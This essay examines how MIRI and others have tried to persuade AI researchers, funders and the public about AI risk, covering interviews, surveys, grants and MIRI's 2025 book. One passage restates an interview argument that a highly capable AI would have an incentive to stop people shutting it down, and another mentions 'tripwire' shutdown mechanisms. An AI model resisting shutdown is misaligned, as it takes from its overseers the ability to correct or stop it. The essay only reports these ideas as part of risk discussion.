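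Muehlhauser proposed that MIRI decide which ideas to explain first through repeated dialogue with informed critics. MIRI would find an intelligent critic who was typical of a group it wanted to influence, such as AI researchers, and ask for their objections. Its staff would write the explanation that best answered those objections, then talk to the critic again once the critic had read it. They would ask why any objection remained or, if none did, what else kept the critic from agreeing, and they might discover that the critic was right.

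MIRI would learn much more from this than from page views, because its staff would see whether a particular explanation changed a particular person's mind. After three rounds, however, a critic has spent far longer on the subject than most AI researchers ever will, and may have come to like the people asking the questions. The critic's final opinion is then weak evidence of how other researchers would respond. MIRI could reduce the problem by trying each new explanation on someone who had not seen the earlier ones.

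### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

Nearly ten years later, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, put the case for worrying about AI to a much larger group of researchers. Gates interviewed 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, several months before the release of ChatGPT. Ninety-two had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five had been recommended. The 97 included 38 doctoral students and at least 15 professors. Gates first published 11 of the transcripts, all from paid Zoom interviews with people who had answered a cold email. Five of those 11 people had opinions on safety that seemed especially worth hearing.

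Gates said the recruitment emails described a survey of how researchers saw AI and did not mention AI safety, which avoided attracting only people who already cared about it. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards friendlier people.

Gates asked each researcher when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments. In the first, a company has an AI chief executive and wants it to maximise profit without exploiting people or causing unwanted side effects. Engineers don't know how to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a machine can optimise, so a highly intelligent system could pursue something its designers never intended. The second was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down.

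Three quarters of the interviewees thought that AI this capable would arrive eventually, but only about a third of those gave a date within 50 years. They were divided on the arguments. Of the 95 people who responded to the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both. Some objectors expected normal development to solve the problem, or testing to catch failures before release. Others said that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen people said they were more concerned about misuse of AI.

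Thirty interviewees who had never heard of AI alignment called the argument valid at some point. This counts against the idea that newcomers need long preparation, though the argument is only one step in the case about human extinction. Interviewees who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to find the argument valid.

Agreement seldom led to an offer of help. Gates asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The true share is probably lower, because Gates often skipped the question with people who had rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need more knowledge, a more specific research question or some incentive. People who declined often said they had other priorities or the wrong skills.

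In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concluded from these answers that outreach should present concrete technical problems close to a researcher's existing work. MIRI had a similar idea in 2013, but its problems were close to mathematical logic, so someone who trained neural networks would have had to change fields to work on them.

### What lasted, and for whom

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had caused them to do something new in their work. These are impressive results for a single conversation with a stranger. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so it cannot have influenced the answers.

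The answers should still be read cautiously. The researchers gave them to the same person who had interviewed them, and there was no control group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could also mean that they had become more sceptical. Strangely, none of those who reported a new action had said in the interview that they would be interested in alignment research. Perhaps they thought they were being asked to abandon their current work, while the new action was something much smaller, such as reading more or discussing the subject with students.

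Gates also tried to predict which researchers a conversation would affect. Neither their sympathy for the arguments nor their expectations about when advanced AI would arrive helped. The best predictor was whether they said they had changed their mind during the interview. Of the 58 people who answered that question, 24 said yes, and they were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (the correlation was 0.49).

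This complicates the use of an audience filter. An organisation that selects sympathetic researchers will have more pleasant conversations, but on Gates's evidence it won't necessarily find the people whom a conversation changes. Sympathy was more common at highly ranked universities, which suggests that the arguments don't appeal only to researchers on the margins of the field. But Gates tested many correlations on fewer than a hundred people, so some will have appeared by chance.

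### Which introductions researchers liked

Gates also helped run a pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*. About 28 randomly chosen authors from machine-learning conferences read or watched eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it.

Machine-learning researchers who rated pieces on AI risk preferred technical ones by others in their field. They gave the highest ratings to posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who years earlier had criticised the way MIRI presented its case, and the lowest to introductions by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both well liked among effective altruists. Readers often objected to philosophical approaches and to an emphasis on fear or existential risk, and they wanted empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers. The researchers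 MIRI approached in 2013 had asked for more formal mathematics. Machine-learning researchers seem to want experiments instead, so a paper that satisfies one group may not satisfy the other.

The study measured how readers rated the texts, but not whether anyone became more concerned about AI or changed their research. Readers may have preferred Steinhardt's posts because they were better argued, or because their claims were easier to accept. One commenter noted that the two unpopular introductions may also have been the most direct about existential risk. The ratings may also have been affected by the suggested reading order, which was the same for everyone, and by the writers' names, which readers could see. Steinhardt's average score for being liked was 5.7 and Gates's own talk came second with 5.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

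### Arkose

Gates then founded Arkose, a non-profit that sought out established machine-learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers, and offered them a one-to-one call about AI safety. Arkose believed that experienced people could contribute to research quickly, and that those who knew little about the field were unlikely to enter it without help.

Arkose staff emailed between 200 and 500 people a week, and 2.3 per cent responded. According to Arkose, 179 of its 311 calls between December 2023 and June 2025 came from emails to authors at leading conferences. In an earlier count by Arkose, 46 per cent of the people it reached by email had no previous knowledge of AI safety. The remaining calls were with people who had been referred or had applied, and who generally knew more.

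Arkose's calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 per cent of participants had only one. Staff introduced catastrophic risks from AI, discussed research related to the participant's expertise and suggested jobs, funding or courses. With academics, Arkose often stressed that AI safety was a serious field in which they could win grants and publish at top conferences. Afterwards it could introduce them to one of about 40 expert advisers. This dealt with the lack of a suitable problem to work on, the obstacle Gates's interviewees had described.

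Arkose judged its results mainly by a form that participants filled in straight after the call. About 52 per cent did so, and 78 per cent of those said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. The share of all participants who benefited could therefore be anywhere from about 41 per cent, if nobody who skipped the form benefited, to 89 per cent, if all of them did. Respondents were also predicting what they would do rather than reporting what they had done. The share who reported acceleration stayed about the same after Victoria Brook took over the calls from Gates, so the result did not depend on one unusually good interviewer.

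An earlier breakdown by Arkose, based on 86 replies, gives the size of the expected effect. About 62 per cent expected an acceleration of up to three months and 14 per cent an acceleration of three to twelve months, while 3.5 per cent reported a significant change of direction. Taking the middle of each range, the first two groups add up to about two months for each person who replied:

(0.616 × 1.5) + (0.139 × 7.5) ≈ 2.0 months

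Arkose estimated that a further year's work would cost about $1,000 per call, which would make a month of acceleration cost roughly $500. If the people who did not reply gained nothing, a month of acceleration would cost nearer $950. Spending per call so far was higher. Arkose received $683,000 in 2023 and expected it to last until about the middle of 2025. Divided among 311 calls, that is about $2,200 each, although the money also paid for setting up the organisation and for its website.

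Even $2,000 would be a bargain for an extra month of a good professor's research. But starting two months earlier adds two months of research only if the person actually starts. Someone who would have joined the field in 2027 and joins slightly sooner adds a little time, but reading a few papers sooner adds almost nothing. The rare calls that change someone's direction could be worth more than all the others together, and a form filled in immediately after a call is a poor way to detect them.

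Arkose sent a second form six months later. When it applied for funding after 223 calls, it had 12 replies and reported that five people had applied for new jobs because of the call and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These are the outcomes that mattered, but 12 people are too few to represent the rest, and those who had done something were probably the most willing to reply. Arkose could have obtained better evidence by randomly choosing half of the people who accepted a call to wait six months for it, as a control group.

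Arkose acknowledged several ways its model might fail. The supply of suitable researchers was limited, and the response rate had fallen from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent, partly because staff had emailed the most promising people first. One call might not be enough to persuade an established researcher to change direction. A shortage of researchers might also not be AI safety's main problem, since many of the best jobs and grants were already very competitive, so a new recruit could displace another candidate rather than add to the total. This was hardly a concern for MIRI in 2013, when it was trying to create a field.

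Arkose closed in June 2025 because it could not raise the $200,000 it needed to continue for a year. It reported that several funders considered it close to their standard but not quite good enough. Most gave little or no explanation. Asked why such good feedback had not convinced the funders, Arkose guessed that they might fear poor outreach would put senior researchers off the subject. Its closure is weak evidence against the method, because the funders may have seen problems in the calls or may just have had better uses for the money.

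### Opinion among AI researchers

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, is the largest survey of the field and analysed 4,260 responses from people who had written papers on AI. The responses date from June and July 2024, so they show opinion about a year and a half after the release of ChatGPT rather than in 2026.

About 3 per cent of the researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing about AI most worried them. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Another 4 per cent named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately although it is close to what MIRI worries about. Of the researchers, 87 per cent thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

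O'Donovan and colleagues regard the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. The figure shows that few researchers put this danger first, but not how many consider it a real possibility. Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe might still worry most about misinformation that is already spreading. An earlier survey asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could predict the future and hides how uncertain they are. Both objections are reasonable, but an organisation planning outreach would want to know both what researchers worry about most and how likely they think a catastrophe is.

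The people whose responses the survey team analysed may also have been unusually interested in the social effects of AI. The team invited 99,516 authors and analysed responses from about 4.3 per cent of them. The reported response rate of 7.6 per cent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

Of the respondents, 51 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities, though the survey did not define the term) is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Gates had found that researchers rarely worried about AI risk unless they expected such systems to arrive. In the survey, too, 5 per cent of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. But O'Donovan and colleagues also found that those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed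 as quickly as possible. An organisation that convinces a researcher that very capable AI is coming may therefore gain a safety researcher, or it may make that researcher keener to build the technology.

None of these studies can show how far opinion has moved since 2013. Gates asked whether advanced AI would ever arrive and O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether it was inevitable, so the fall from 75 to 51 per cent need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Even if repeated surveys with the same questions showed growing concern, outreach would be only one possible cause. Over the same years, researchers could see AI systems improving enormously, and well-known scientists such as Hinton spoke publicly about the danger. The field also grew, so later surveys include many people who were not yet researchers when MIRI held its workshops.

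Personal outreach was too small to shift researchers' average opinion by itself. O'Donovan and colleagues counted 165,226 authors of AI papers between 2020 and early 2024, while Gates's interviews and Arkose's calls together reached about 400 people. If every conversation had turned a sceptic into a worried researcher, the share of worried researchers would have risen by about a quarter of a percentage point. Books and open letters reached many more researchers, but their effect is hard to isolate because they appeared while the technology was changing quickly and no survey had a comparison group of researchers who had missed them.

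## Reaching funders

Nobody knows whether MIRI's work in 2013 made a catastrophe less likely, but MIRI could report fairly precisely how much money it received. A donation is an outcome of outreach as well as a source of income, but it shows only that the donor thought the work valuable, not that it was. It may not even be a gain for the field, if the donor would otherwise have given the money to the Future of Humanity Institute.

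Outreach to funders also only needs to reach very few people. MIRI reviewed its fundraising for March 2013 to February 2014, a period it chose because gifts to its winter fundraiser often arrived late.

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur | $525,000 | 32% |
| Peter Thiel, an investor | $250,000 | 15% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $100,000 | 6% |
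| Other individuals, with matching gifts from companies | $690,000 | 42% |
| Donations in kind | $89,000 | 5% |
| Shopping and card schemes | $5,000 | under 1% |

Three people gave more than half of the total. McCaleb's gift was almost as large as the organisation's budget for 2009. He gave it in XRP, a cryptocurrency whose price then rose sharply. By late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of its holding for $227,000, so at those prices the whole gift was worth about $900,000.

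MIRI reported that its funding had grown by about 75 per cent since 2012. Excluding gifts in kind, this implies an income of roughly $900,000 in 2012 and $1.57 million in 2013. Without McCaleb's gift, the growth would have been about 17 per cent. An organisation can therefore raise much more money by persuading one donor, even if its appeal to everyone else has hardly changed.

Muehlhauser warned against comparing the years. Until 2012, some supporters had bought tickets to the Singularity Summit instead of donating, or had donated less because of the ticket. During 2012, MIRI's accounts also included much of the income and spending of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the training organisation it was setting up. When CFAR became independent, some of MIRI's donors moved their support there, as planned, which reduced MIRI's income but still funded work that its founders wanted done.

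### Which outreach the donors remembered

MIRI counted first-time donors separately from those who had given in an earlier year. It also separately counted people whose giving reached $5,000 for the first time, including employer matching. The distinction matters because a returning donor's gift may result more from earlier outreach than from anything MIRI did in 2013. Muehlhauser considered these counts noisier than the totals.

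He also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 how they had first heard of MIRI. Of about 35 who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Less Wrong or on Overcoming Bias, an older blog, and only four named his Harry Potter novel. The novel had been the most common answer when Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers the same question. The difference may be because Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences before he began the novel, and people may take years to go from reading about AI to giving thousands of dollars.

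About half of these donors also said they were excited about MIRI's new focus on technical research. MIRI had cut its public outreach that year, and its income rose. The cut might have helped, because it left staff more time for the work these donors wanted to support.

MIRI still found it very difficult to gain donors who had not already spent a long time with effective altruism, applied rationality or the subject of existential risk. The donations that followed its talks at the Effective Altruism Summit fit this pattern. Muehlhauser decided that MIRI would usually direct new contacts to those communities instead of immediately asking for money.

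In MIRI's *Donor Story #1*, an anonymous supporter says that discussions on Less Wrong convinced them that Friendly AI, MIRI's term for AI whose goals are reliably good for people, was more urgent than their earlier concerns. The donor then read MIRI's blog and papers, mostly to check a decision they had nearly made.

Holden Karnofsky's public attack on MIRI increased the donor's trust in the organisation. The donor thought several of his objections were plainly wrong, then found that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had rejected them for similar reasons. The donor reasoned that if someone as intelligent as Karnofsky could misunderstand the problem, few organisations were likely to get it right. But the donor had learned about the subject from Yudkowsky, so their agreement with him is not surprising. The donor knew this and spent four months reconsidering before giving.

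The donor was already convinced but kept putting off the decision until a matching offer in MIRI's summer fundraiser prompted the gift, so the offer may have changed only the date. Credit is just as hard to divide among the forum, the critique and the replies to it, and MIRI did not produce the critique. MIRI also published the story to find out what it was doing right, and chose someone who had donated, so the story leaves out people who read the same arguments and did not give.

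### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky was much harder to persuade. He had co-founded GiveWell to find charities that could show good results, and its readers kept asking him about the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. The post's author planned to attend the next Singularity Summit to learn more.

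Tallinn defended the institute in an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. He valued the Summit as a place to spread ideas about AI risk, and wanted research on safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI behaving abnormally. He admitted that nobody could yet assess the value of such tools, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his difficulty.

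In May 2012 he set out his full case on Less Wrong in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which became the forum's most upvoted article ever, according to the Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*. He made three objections to the institute's view of AI:

- An AI built to pursue "Friendly" goals would still be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the design, Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous result above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them.
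- The institute had neglected "tool" AI. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best, and leaves the driver to decide. Karnofsky thought that a very advanced AI could work in the same way, recommending actions without taking them, and could then help people solve the remaining safety problems.
- Technology might change so much that present theories about Friendly AI would become useless. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter.

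Supporters had told him that such a large danger justified a donation even if the institute had only a tiny chance of success. An example with invented figures shows why a funder might resist this argument. Suppose a grant of $1 million lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If the grant instead lowers the chance by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average, at $125,000 each. No evaluator could measure the difference between these two effects, so the funder's decision depends almost entirely on a guess.

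Karnofsky therefore gave a lot of weight to the organisation itself. Paul Crowley, a Less Wrong user, reposted this part of the argument for separate discussion as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* (2012). Karnofsky wanted more impressive endorsements. He had been told that Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil supported the institute, but after watching both speak at Summits he thought they disagreed with it. He also wanted tests the institute could fail, and found its goals either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers. Most staff time seemed to go on Less Wrong posts and rationality training, which neither advanced the theory nor engaged the people likely to build advanced AI. Finally, a thief had taken $118,803 from the institute in 2009, about 22 per cent of that year's budget.

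He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later grants. He thought withholding money from the institute would serve its mission better than donating, because of the incentives that withholding would create.

### The institute's reply

Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique and conceded much of it. In his *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it had been poorly managed, and said it had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He also said that work whose results might come 30 years later was difficult to test. He did not accept that tool AI solved the problem, because such systems could have hidden dangers too, and even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an AI that acted by itself.

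In effect, his answer about staff time explained how the whole period of outreach was meant to lead to research. A research team on Friendly AI needed at least a few million dollars a year and enough capable people who cared about the danger. The institute had neither, so it had used Less Wrong, the novel and the Summit to find them. One commenter asked how donors could know they were not just paying for more movement-building, with no real progress. The worry was reasonable, because an organisation that does not have to say how many supporters are enough can keep recruiting people to fund more recruitment. MIRI's move to research the following year partly answered this concern.

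Muehlhauser also thought that withholding donations would not reform the institute. Better management and accounts cost money, and donors did not find them exciting. One commenter said that a friend studying accounting refused to give to any charity without an outside audit. Muehlhauser answered that the institute first needed donations to pay for one.

The critique helped persuade the anonymous donor to give, but one commenter on Crowley's post, who had often heard that donating was a good idea, said it had strongly persuaded them of the opposite. Nobody counted how many people reacted in each way. Another commenter, who had experience with Wikimedia, thought the institute should seek many small donors, partly to depend less on the opinion of large ones.

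### What Karnofsky asked in 2013

Karnofsky called the October 2013 meeting with MIRI because he and his friends Amodei and Steinhardt kept criticising its strategy without really knowing what it was doing or why. According to MIRI's transcript, he had three main questions, none of them about how many people MIRI had reached. He wanted to know whether MIRI should try to build a Friendly AI itself, perhaps with a partner, or produce research for others to use, whether its technical research problems would prove useful in either case, and whether it was engaging the people who mattered most.

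Yudkowsky wanted to gather people who would do the research, and did not expect to hand safety methods to a careless AI project at the last moment. Muehlhauser added that technical work attracted more capable people than strategy research did, and was more interesting to academics. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians were the best people for the job.

The disagreement that mattered most to funders was over how much work a problem needed before outsiders could take it on. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in ordinary English was enough, because academics know how to turn a vague problem into a precise one. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve 50 to 80 per cent of a problem first. A donor could start a lot of academic research by paying for some clear essays if Steinhardt and Amodei were right, but would have to pay MIRI's own researchers for years if Yudkowsky was. In its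 published summary, MIRI reports both views without endorsing either.

MIRI and Holden Karnofsky did not settle their disagreement, but they kept talking. MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014) covers another meeting in January and lists three earlier published conversations with him. MIRI spent many hours on one sceptic, which made sense if he might later direct a lot of money.

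### Open Philanthropy's grants

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which became MIRI's largest funder.

| Year of award | Grant | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

The four grants come to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy made the first despite serious doubts. It found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. According to a published summary of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2016)*, Open Philanthropy's technical advisers thought the research had limited potential to reduce AI risk. They agreed that it was unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the method behind today's leading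 AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway. The summary gives three reasons: MIRI might improve, it had explained the problem of aligning AI with human values early on, and it had increased the supply of research. The last two are partly results of outreach, so MIRI's earlier efforts to spread its ideas may have helped it win money that its papers alone would not have won. MIRI (2016) said the grant was its largest to date and had a strong chance of renewal.

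Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI in 2017 at two and a half times the previous yearly amount. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, it wrote that a year earlier it had been unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had struggled to judge its technical quality. It used a different procedure for the next grant, and *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists a committee for effective altruism support as the investigator.

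The 2020 grant was much larger, although Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*. The committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Good Ventures supplied $6.24 million, and Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, provided the other $1.46 million. MIRI expected this money and the rest of the 2019 grant to cover about 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021.

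In December 2020, ten months after the award, Soares wrote that MIRI's main research programme had largely failed. The award may still have been a reasonable decision when it was made. But MIRI's success with its largest funder peaked that same year, so its income was a poor guide to how the research was going. Relying heavily on one funder is also risky. If a funder that supplies 60 per cent of a budget leaves, the organisation has to replace one and a half times what it raises from everyone else.

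MIRI's conversations with Karnofsky probably helped him understand its work, but it is unclear how much of the $14.6 million they brought in. Bostrom's book, the growing interest of AI researchers and rapid progress in AI all came between the meetings and the first grant, and any of these might have changed his mind. Open Philanthropy was also supporting other groups. *Future of Life Institute — General Support* describes a $100,000 grant to what Open Philanthropy called a research and outreach organisation. Open Philanthropy again had some reservations, but it liked the institute's earlier work and thought that more of it might create further opportunities.

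### Reports that are also appeals

Most of what outsiders know about MIRI's outreach in 2013 comes from MIRI, which needed money from its readers. The fundraising part of the review ends with a request for monthly donations and an invitation for anyone considering a large gift to email Muehlhauser. MIRI wanted to raise $1.7 million the following year. Other small institutes that assess their own work, such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, face the same conflict of interest.

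Muehlhauser did not necessarily exaggerate. He reported talks with no known result, suspicious Facebook figures and workshop participants who did less research afterwards than he had hoped. But some of these admissions did MIRI little harm. It had already decided to cut direct outreach and wanted donors to fund research, which it described more favourably, so poor outreach results supported its plan. His admission about the workshops is stronger evidence of honesty, because MIRI was asking for money to run more of them.

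Candour may also have helped the institute raise money from this audience. Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's admission of past faults significantly in the institute's favour. But an organisation can't be sure that candour will bring in donations. Yudkowsky said the board expected to lose donations by reporting the 2009 theft, but reported it partly because it owed donors honesty. A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply suggested that detailed reports might discourage supporters, since each new statement gives them something else to disagree with.

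Outside checks helped, although they were not fully independent. For the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt drafted the summary, Yudkowsky rewrote his own side, and everyone had to approve the result. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's grant pages before publication, but the strong reservations about MIRI's research stayed in. A potential funder that pays for its own reviews has less reason to flatter the applicant, though once it has made several grants, it may want to believe those grants were wise.

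### The 2025 fundraiser

In late 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. By then it was asking donors to support public warnings and policy work, and it did not know how many of its former funders would support this work. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach. In its appeal, MIRI described a bestselling book, interviews with millions of views and encouraging conversations with politicians. It also said it was too early to judge the book's effects with confidence, and that it needed to hire someone to measure which messages worked.

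One reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets from the last several years, with the cost of each project and any later effects. For projects MIRI considered too dangerous to describe, the reader suggested giving the hours spent and the kind of work. Thirteen years earlier, Karnofsky had asked for clearer measures of success.

Replying to a reader, a MIRI employee said that MIRI published some lists and budget figures but wanted freedom to try unusual projects, many of which would fail. The employee added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known result should give MIRI less of their money. The reader then asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and why a funder should prefer MIRI to other organisations that also changed course often but still answered such questions.

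Speaking personally, the employee named the book and MIRI's older research on the foundations of agency as clear successes. The employee thought the research effort of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing, and said that smaller, clearer projects had succeeded more often than large or vague ones. The employee gave no costs for individual projects and no measure of the book's effect on readers.

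The argument behind it is sensible. If one project in 20 achieves nearly all the good, a donor who demands evidence from each will discourage the projects most worth trying. But someone also has to recognise the one success, and notice if there isn't one. A donor could accept many failures and still ask MIRI to say in advance what would count as a success.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker, offered to match the first $1.6 million that others gave to MIRI. According to MIRI, the fund would pay only as much as other donors had given by the end of December, so the match depended on donations and not on any effect of MIRI's work. The offer could double a gift only if other donations totalled less than $1.6 million. MIRI needed $4.4 million from donors to reach its target, so if it came close, a single gift would not have changed the match.

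Arkose, by contrast, could report feedback and a cost per call, but funders still turned it down. Neither case shows what evidence a major funder would accept from an outreach organisation in 2026. Some assessors have proposed an answer for videos, at least, by scoring their cost-effectiveness.

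## Warning the public directly since 2023

In 2025 MIRI asked donors to fund public warnings, returning to work it had largely given up in 2013. It had turned to governments because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and governments could halt AI development if enough voters and officials wanted them to. The public also seemed more willing to listen. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the release of ChatGPT appeared to have shifted the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in politics without seeming absurd.

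Campaigners also had historical precedents. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* credits the movements against nuclear weapons with creating the pressure that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It concludes that only a mass movement can outweigh the commercial incentive to build advanced AI quickly. But these successes were chosen with hindsight, and the 1963 treaty came a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the leaders themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) bases a similar conclusion on research into lobbying. When voters do not rank an issue highly, officials and interest groups mostly decide it, and the technology industry is a powerful interest group. Trippenbach and colleagues agree with MIRI on the need to reach the public but disagree about what to tell it.

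### MIRI's 2024 strategy

MIRI aimed to convince major powers to shut down development of the most capable ("frontier") AI systems worldwide. It expected that lawmakers, bargaining as usual, would weaken a law meant to prevent extinction until it could no longer do so. It thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children. In the meantime, MIRI asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", the agreements and controls over computing power that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

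Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and to avoid seeming strange, but MIRI refused. It said that many other organisations were already putting the case moderately, though some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage them. Its most important reason was that a moderate message could not win support for a measure as drastic as a worldwide halt. This follows if a halt is necessary, since a voter who has heard only that AI may eliminate some jobs has no reason to want one.

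Reporters often ask why nobody could just unplug a dangerous AI, and most of the couple of dozen questions that MIRI regularly heard from the public were about as basic. Answering them did not seem to require a researcher, so MIRI could hire writers. It found that explaining AI risk to a good writer was easier than teaching someone who already agreed with MIRI to write well. MIRI still wanted to debate with technical people, because they would hold its arguments to a higher standard. It did not plan to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his limited time and energy were already restricting what it could do.

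MIRI planned interviews and social-media posts that would follow the news, and books and web pages that would stay useful for years. Someone might hear of MIRI on a talk show, read its website, and then subscribe to a newsletter that kept the subject in mind. In principle, MIRI could see where in this process it was losing people, but it found individual channels hard to measure and tried many of them at once.

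Some readers who shared MIRI's fears thought its certainty would damage its credibility. One suggested telling the public that experts disagree enormously, which should be alarming enough and would be much easier to defend. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that it would be dishonest for MIRI to profess uncertainty when its leaders were sure. MIRI could give its own view and also describe the range of others, but a campaign allows very little time for explanation, and an audience may remember only one of the two.

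### The book

The largest project to come out of the strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. In a newsletter of the same title (2025), MIRI called the book its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public". The book argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like today's, everyone on Earth will die. A long online supplement covers details the book leaves out.

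According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read, while others dismissed it. MIRI used the book to raise an alarm, and producing and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

A place on a bestseller list is a poor measure of how many new people a book has reached. MIRI had urged its supporters to preorder the book and offered those who did two online events with the authors. MIRI (2026) later said that the book might never have made the list without its community's help. Some of the buyers therefore already agreed with the book. Their purchases may still have been useful, because a bestseller attracts reviews and space in shops.

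MIRI has more direct evidence about politicians. Several members of Congress told it that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026 and mentioned the book in late February when announcing his push for legislation on keeping AI controllable. The notice for Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) says someone also cited the book in the House of Lords, but the notice is publicity for a talk by one of the book's authors.

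Sherman's announcement is better evidence than the private remarks, since politicians have reasons to be polite to authors they meet. It still doesn't show what he would have done without the book, because he may have already held the view and found the book convenient to cite. MIRI welcomed his bill but thought that only international coordination would be enough. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders said at an April 2026 forum on the existential threat of AI that the Senate had not seriously discussed it.

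The book was less suited to people who already knew the field. Clara Collier wrote in her Asterisk review, *More Was Possible*, that roughly the first two thirds repeat a case made on blogs and in papers mostly between 2005 and 2008. Many more people have taken up AI safety since then, and plenty of them reject parts of that case. Newcomers can learn just as well from an old argument, but specialists want to know how it stands up to later work. MIRI had accepted this drawback in advance, since its strategy did not depend on convincing most AI experts.

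### Borrowing authority

An open letter requires less of its readers than a book. Readers of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023 only have to believe that the hundreds of AI researchers and business leaders who signed it know more about AI than they do, without following an argument about machine goals. The signatures also make it hard to dismiss the warning as hostility to technology.

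A joint letter can contain only what all its signatories accept. The one-sentence statement calls the risk of extinction a global priority but proposes no policy, so the head of an AI company could sign it and go on as before. The Future of Life Institute's letter did call for a pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, but no pause followed. Wilson nevertheless believes that the letter widened the range of acceptable opinion and led to the British government's AI safety summit and an American executive order. It may have contributed, but ChatGPT, Hinton's resignation and the statement were also attracting attention in the same period.

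*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70 per cent endorsed the statement's wording. In a survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year, only about 40 per cent did. These figures don't show whether the statement changed any minds, because neither poll has a comparable one from before the statement was published.

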